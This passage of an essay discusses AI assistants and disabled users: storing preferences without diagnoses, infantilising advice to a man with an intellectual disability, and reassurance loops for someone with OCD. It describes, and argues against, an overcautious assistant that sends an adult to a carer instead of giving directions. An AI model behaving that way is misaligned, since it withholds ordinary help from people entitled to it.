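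An assistant can reduce the risk by saving the instruction without the diagnosis. "Use short paragraphs" reveals less than "has dyslexia" and is more useful for writing an answer. The assistant should ask before saving anything, show the user what it has saved and make it easy to delete. It should apply each preference only where it is relevant, so that a request for clear spreadsheet instructions doesn't change its dating advice.

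This won't work for every need. The woman with epilepsy might ask about swimming in March and cycling in June, and the assistant can give safer advice in June if it remembers her epilepsy. She might reasonably want it to, or she might prefer to mention epilepsy only when she thinks it matters. She should decide, and the assistant should tell her when it uses the information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people should be able to find out why a model treats them as it does, so that they can question anything unfair. A short note such as "I included this because you told me about your seizures" would give her the reason and let her correct anything out of date.

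To test memory, a researcher could create two accounts, save "use short paragraphs" in one and ask both for advice about work, health and relationships. The answers should differ in paragraph length but recommend the same things about equally often. After the researcher deletes the preference, that difference should disappear.

### When does support become infantilising?

Suppose a man with an intellectual disability asks an assistant how to take a train to another city alone. He is an adult who asked for directions, and an assistant that tells him to ask a carer first every time could stop him from learning to travel. There is an argument for that advice, because he might get lost or trust the wrong person, and the assistant can't see how well he manages. A friend who knew him might raise the same concern.

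A better answer would help him reach the city safely by giving him the steps one at a time, telling him what to do if he misses the train, and suggesting that he save the phone number of someone he could call. If he says he has got lost before, the assistant could suggest doing the journey once with a friend. Unlike sending him to a carer, that advice would be based on something that happened to him and not only on his diagnosis.

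Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". This is a good rule against needless caution, but the word "intelligent" is awkward because a person's right to make ordinary decisions shouldn't depend on intelligence, and some people make good decisions with help. A developer could include people with intellectual disabilities among its reviewers and ask them which answers they would want for themselves.

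### When could an answer make things worse?

A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks an assistant whether his front door is locked. He has said he checked it twice, so the assistant says it probably is. He asks again two minutes later, and then eight more times. Each answer calms him briefly, but repeated reassurance can help keep the disorder going. Refusing to answer an adult's simple question is paternalistic, though, and the assistant may be wrong about why he is asking.

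An assistant can't tell from repetition alone whether a user's questions are compulsive. A woman with dementia might ask the same question ten times because she doesn't remember the answer, and she needs a kind, complete reply every time. It would be cruel to treat her questions as a compulsion. But replying the same way to a man with OCD, as if he had forgotten the answer, could make his OCD worse.

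Askell and colleagues suggest that people should rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. The man could apply this standard himself by setting a rule when he is calm, perhaps with his therapist: "If I ask about the door more than once, remind me that I don't want reassurance." The assistant would then be following his own plan. He should be able to change the rule, though perhaps only after a delay, because he may want to cancel it just when it is meant to help.

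Without such a plan, the assistant could answer, mention that he has asked several times, and ask whether another answer would help or he would rather do something else. It shouldn't suggest that he has OCD. If he says he can smell gas, it should give the safety instructions every time he asks. People with OCD, people with dementia and clinicians who treat them could write test conversations for each of these situations, including some where a person repeats a question only because the first answer was unclear.
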